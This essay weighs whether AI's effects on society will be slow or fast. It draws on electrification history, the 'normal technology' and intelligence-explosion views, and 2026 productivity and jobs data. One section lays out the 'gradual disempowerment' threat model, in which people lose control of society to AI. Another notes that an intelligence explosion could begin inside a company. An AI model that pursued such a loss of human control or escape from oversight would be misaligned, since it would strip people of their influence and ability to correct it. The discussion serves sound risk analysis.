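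Owners had little reason to scrap steam-powered factories that still worked, and electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914–17. Architects and engineers also had to work out new layouts for each kind of factory. Once the change came, it was fast. According to David and Wright, output per hour in American manufacturing grew by 1.5% a year from 1899 to 1914 and by 5.1% a year from 1919 to 1929.

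Rising labour costs contributed to that surge alongside electric motors. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50% to 70% more, relative to other prices, than it had a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to reorganise work just as motors made it possible.

David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, argued that computers would follow a similar course because people would need decades to develop new skills, forms of organisation, regulations and habits. American productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s, but it slowed again after about 2005.

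AI could spread faster than electric motors did. A company can start using a new model over the internet without rebuilding anything. AI can also help rewrite software, retrain staff and draft new procedures, whereas a motor could not help design a factory. The online essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, AI will not necessarily keep behaving like earlier technologies. Electrification is good evidence that organisations adapt slowly when people do all the adapting, but weaker evidence of how quickly they will adapt with AI's help.

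### What changed in the normal-technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed self-improving AI in their 2025 essay, and they explained why in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later that year. Many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For instance, a hospital's AI system does not gain the legal right to prescribe drugs by becoming better at diagnosis. They also thought researchers were nowhere near building AI that could improve itself.

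By July 2026 Narayanan had added an explicit condition. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference, he defended the framework as correct unless a break such as recursive self-improvement occurs (Narayanan, 2026). Even then, he did not expect any laboratory achievement to put everyone out of work suddenly.

The revision went further in November, when Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. It will study, among other things, how close AI is to automating AI research. They now take that possibility seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the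 resulting papers.

Kapoor and colleagues still think that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects, but they treat the obstacles as problems people can work on. In medicine, technological optimists expect AI to cure nearly all diseases soon, and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept the sceptics' point and ask how to make testing faster, for example by doing more of it in computer simulations. This is more useful than only pointing to the delay, but it makes the original forecast of decades less secure, because faster trials would let AI change medicine sooner.

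The general theory is hard to refute. The *guide* says many readers will see it as almost a tautology, and advises them not to lose confidence in it because of a new technical breakthrough. That advice is reasonable for the claim that AI must be put to use before it affects society. But the forecast that the transformation will take decades is much riskier, and economic statistics could prove it wrong.

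### A century of progress in a few years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also start from the slowness of institutions, but they consider it a danger. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

One calculation compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human effort grows by about 4% a year. Running an AI model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper each year, while the amount of compute available to run models grows about 2.5-fold, so AI effort could grow about 25-fold a year. Suppose that people contribute 100 units of research and AI contributes 1. A year later, people contribute 104 and AI 25, so total effort has grown by 28%. The year after that, people contribute 108 and AI 625, so the total has grown more than fivefold since the previous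 year.

Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because ideas get harder to find and experiments take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for some of this. They expect the fastest gains in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower gains in drug development and particle physics. Their forecast also depends on the 25-fold growth continuing at least until AI matches human researchers, which is uncertain.

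To show what such speed would mean for governments, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. Physicists would test an atomic bomb about 200 days after discovering fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People would not think any faster, so it would be like living through the century at its real pace while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

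Official schedules can add further delays. In 2020, advisers to the US drug regulator met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. One possible reason is that the regulator must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry most about decisions that later generations could not easily undo, such as who controls the most powerful AI, what rights digital minds have, and who owns resources in space. Some good options may also disappear early. For example, rival countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will lead, but a country that has already won would have much less reason to agree.

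The two accounts are easier to reconcile if some uses of AI need widespread cooperation and others don't. Millions of doctors, patients and officials have to change their habits before AI transforms medicine, but a government that wants a new weapon or better surveillance needs only one capable organisation. The discovery of nuclear fission led to a bomb in less than seven years, but the first nuclear power stations opened only in the mid-1950s, and nuclear power has never supplied as much as a fifth of the world's electricity. AI's most dangerous uses could likewise arrive long before most of its benefits.

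### The American economy at the end of 2026

If AI were already transforming the whole American economy, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour had grown 2.1% over the previous year, which was at the low end of its range for the past two years. Manufacturing productivity grew more than twice as fast in the 1920s.

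Employment has changed little overall. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000 jobs, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Goldman Sachs also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, so building AI has so far been at least as visible in the job figures as using it.

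Layoffs are an imperfect measure of AI's effect on employment. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and a company can stop hiring graduates because AI does their work without laying anyone off. Goldman Sachs sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times's *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). The year is on track to be the first with labour's share below half since records began in 1929. The share began drifting down around 1970, long before AI could explain it, although a fall is also what one would expect if AI were replacing workers.

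In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) calls AI outside work "still a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks the full change could take a century. The statistics support the view that people need time to turn new abilities into economic growth, but they can't show how long the delay will last, since American productivity grew slowly for three decades before its surge in the 1920s.

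Codreanu and colleagues conclude in *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026) that when AI makes some stages of research easier, later stages such as testing and checking hold back progress. They surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

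These are scientists' own estimates, so they may overstate the time saved. The growing backlogs are still a problem for the forecast of a century's progress in a decade, which requires experiments to speed up along with ideas. Laboratories might clear the backlogs with robots or better simulations, much as factories eventually gained more from electricity by rebuilding around it, but this would take money and time.

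### How people could lose control gradually

A slow transition could still be irreversible. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society without an intelligence explosion and without any AI system seizing power. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Governments and companies depend on people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers.
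2. This dependence gives people influence beyond their formal rights. Workers can strike, and a government that mistreats its citizens may lose revenue or face a revolt.
3. AI takes over more work because it is cheaper or better. An organisation that keeps people in those jobs falls behind its rivals, so even leaders who dislike the change go along with it.
4. People lose influence as a result. A strike costs little if AI can do the strikers' work, and a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to please its citizens.
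5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. The owners of AI spend their growing income on politics, new laws favour more automation, and a culture increasingly produced by AI makes people less inclined to object.
6. Eventually people cannot reverse the process, because doing so would require the influence they have lost.

History offers some support for the idea that people have more political influence when the state needs them. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and to many women in 1918, after a war that had depended on mass armies and munitions workers. Many governments that live on oil revenue tax their citizens lightly and are less accountable to them. Norway is an important exception. It was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one, putting much of the revenue into a public fund. Strong institutions can therefore survive at least some reduction in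 the state's economic dependence on its citizens.

Pensioners are another reason for doubt. They no longer work, but they have great political influence in many democracies because they vote. If the law also gave everyone a share of the income from AI, people could stay prosperous without jobs. Still, pensioners live in countries that depend on the work of their children and neighbours. Nobody knows how well elections or property rights would protect people in a country that needed almost no human work.

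People may also keep more of the work than the argument assumes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of jobs to consist of controlling AI. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, yet Narayanan cites projections that the profession will grow for decades. This counts against jobs disappearing quickly. But if AI became better than people at supervising AI, competition would push companies to automate that work too. The argument is therefore much stronger if AI can eventually replace nearly everyone than if it leaves people with essential tasks.

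Loyal AI assistants might warn people about what they are losing and help them organise. But an AI system loyal to a company also helps it replace its staff, so users would still compete with each other even if AI obeyed them.

Labour's share of income is a rough measure of the process. In the United States it is about half, which means that employers still depend heavily on people. If the share fell quickly for many years and governments came to rely much less on wage taxes, the argument would deserve more weight.

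### What people reversed in 2026

Governments, schools and companies all held back AI in 2026, but they restricted its availability and left the underlying capability in place.

| Case | What people stopped or reversed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| US order to Anthropic, 12 June | Access to two models, until 1 July | The models themselves |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | A planned release | The knowledge of how to build such a model |
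| School bans in New York City and Los Angeles, announced in September | Students' permission to use generative AI | The technology, and access to it outside school |

The US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored them 19 days later. The episode shows that a government can almost immediately cut off access to a leading model that one company controls. A model that people had already downloaded would be much harder to withdraw, because copies could be on computers anywhere in the world.

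OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). These tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Competition did not force the company to release the model. But OpenAI continued to develop and release more advanced AI, and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026).

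If AI mainly affects society when people use it, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, keeping a model from customers removes much of the risk. But an intelligence explosion could begin inside a company, with models that no customer has used. Stopping it would require limits on how the company uses its own AI for research.

New York's school ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026). These bans may preserve an alternative to AI, though they did not make it less capable. Teachers in both cities still know how to set and mark work that students do without AI. If schools had relied on AI for a generation, they would have to train teachers in these skills before a ban could work.
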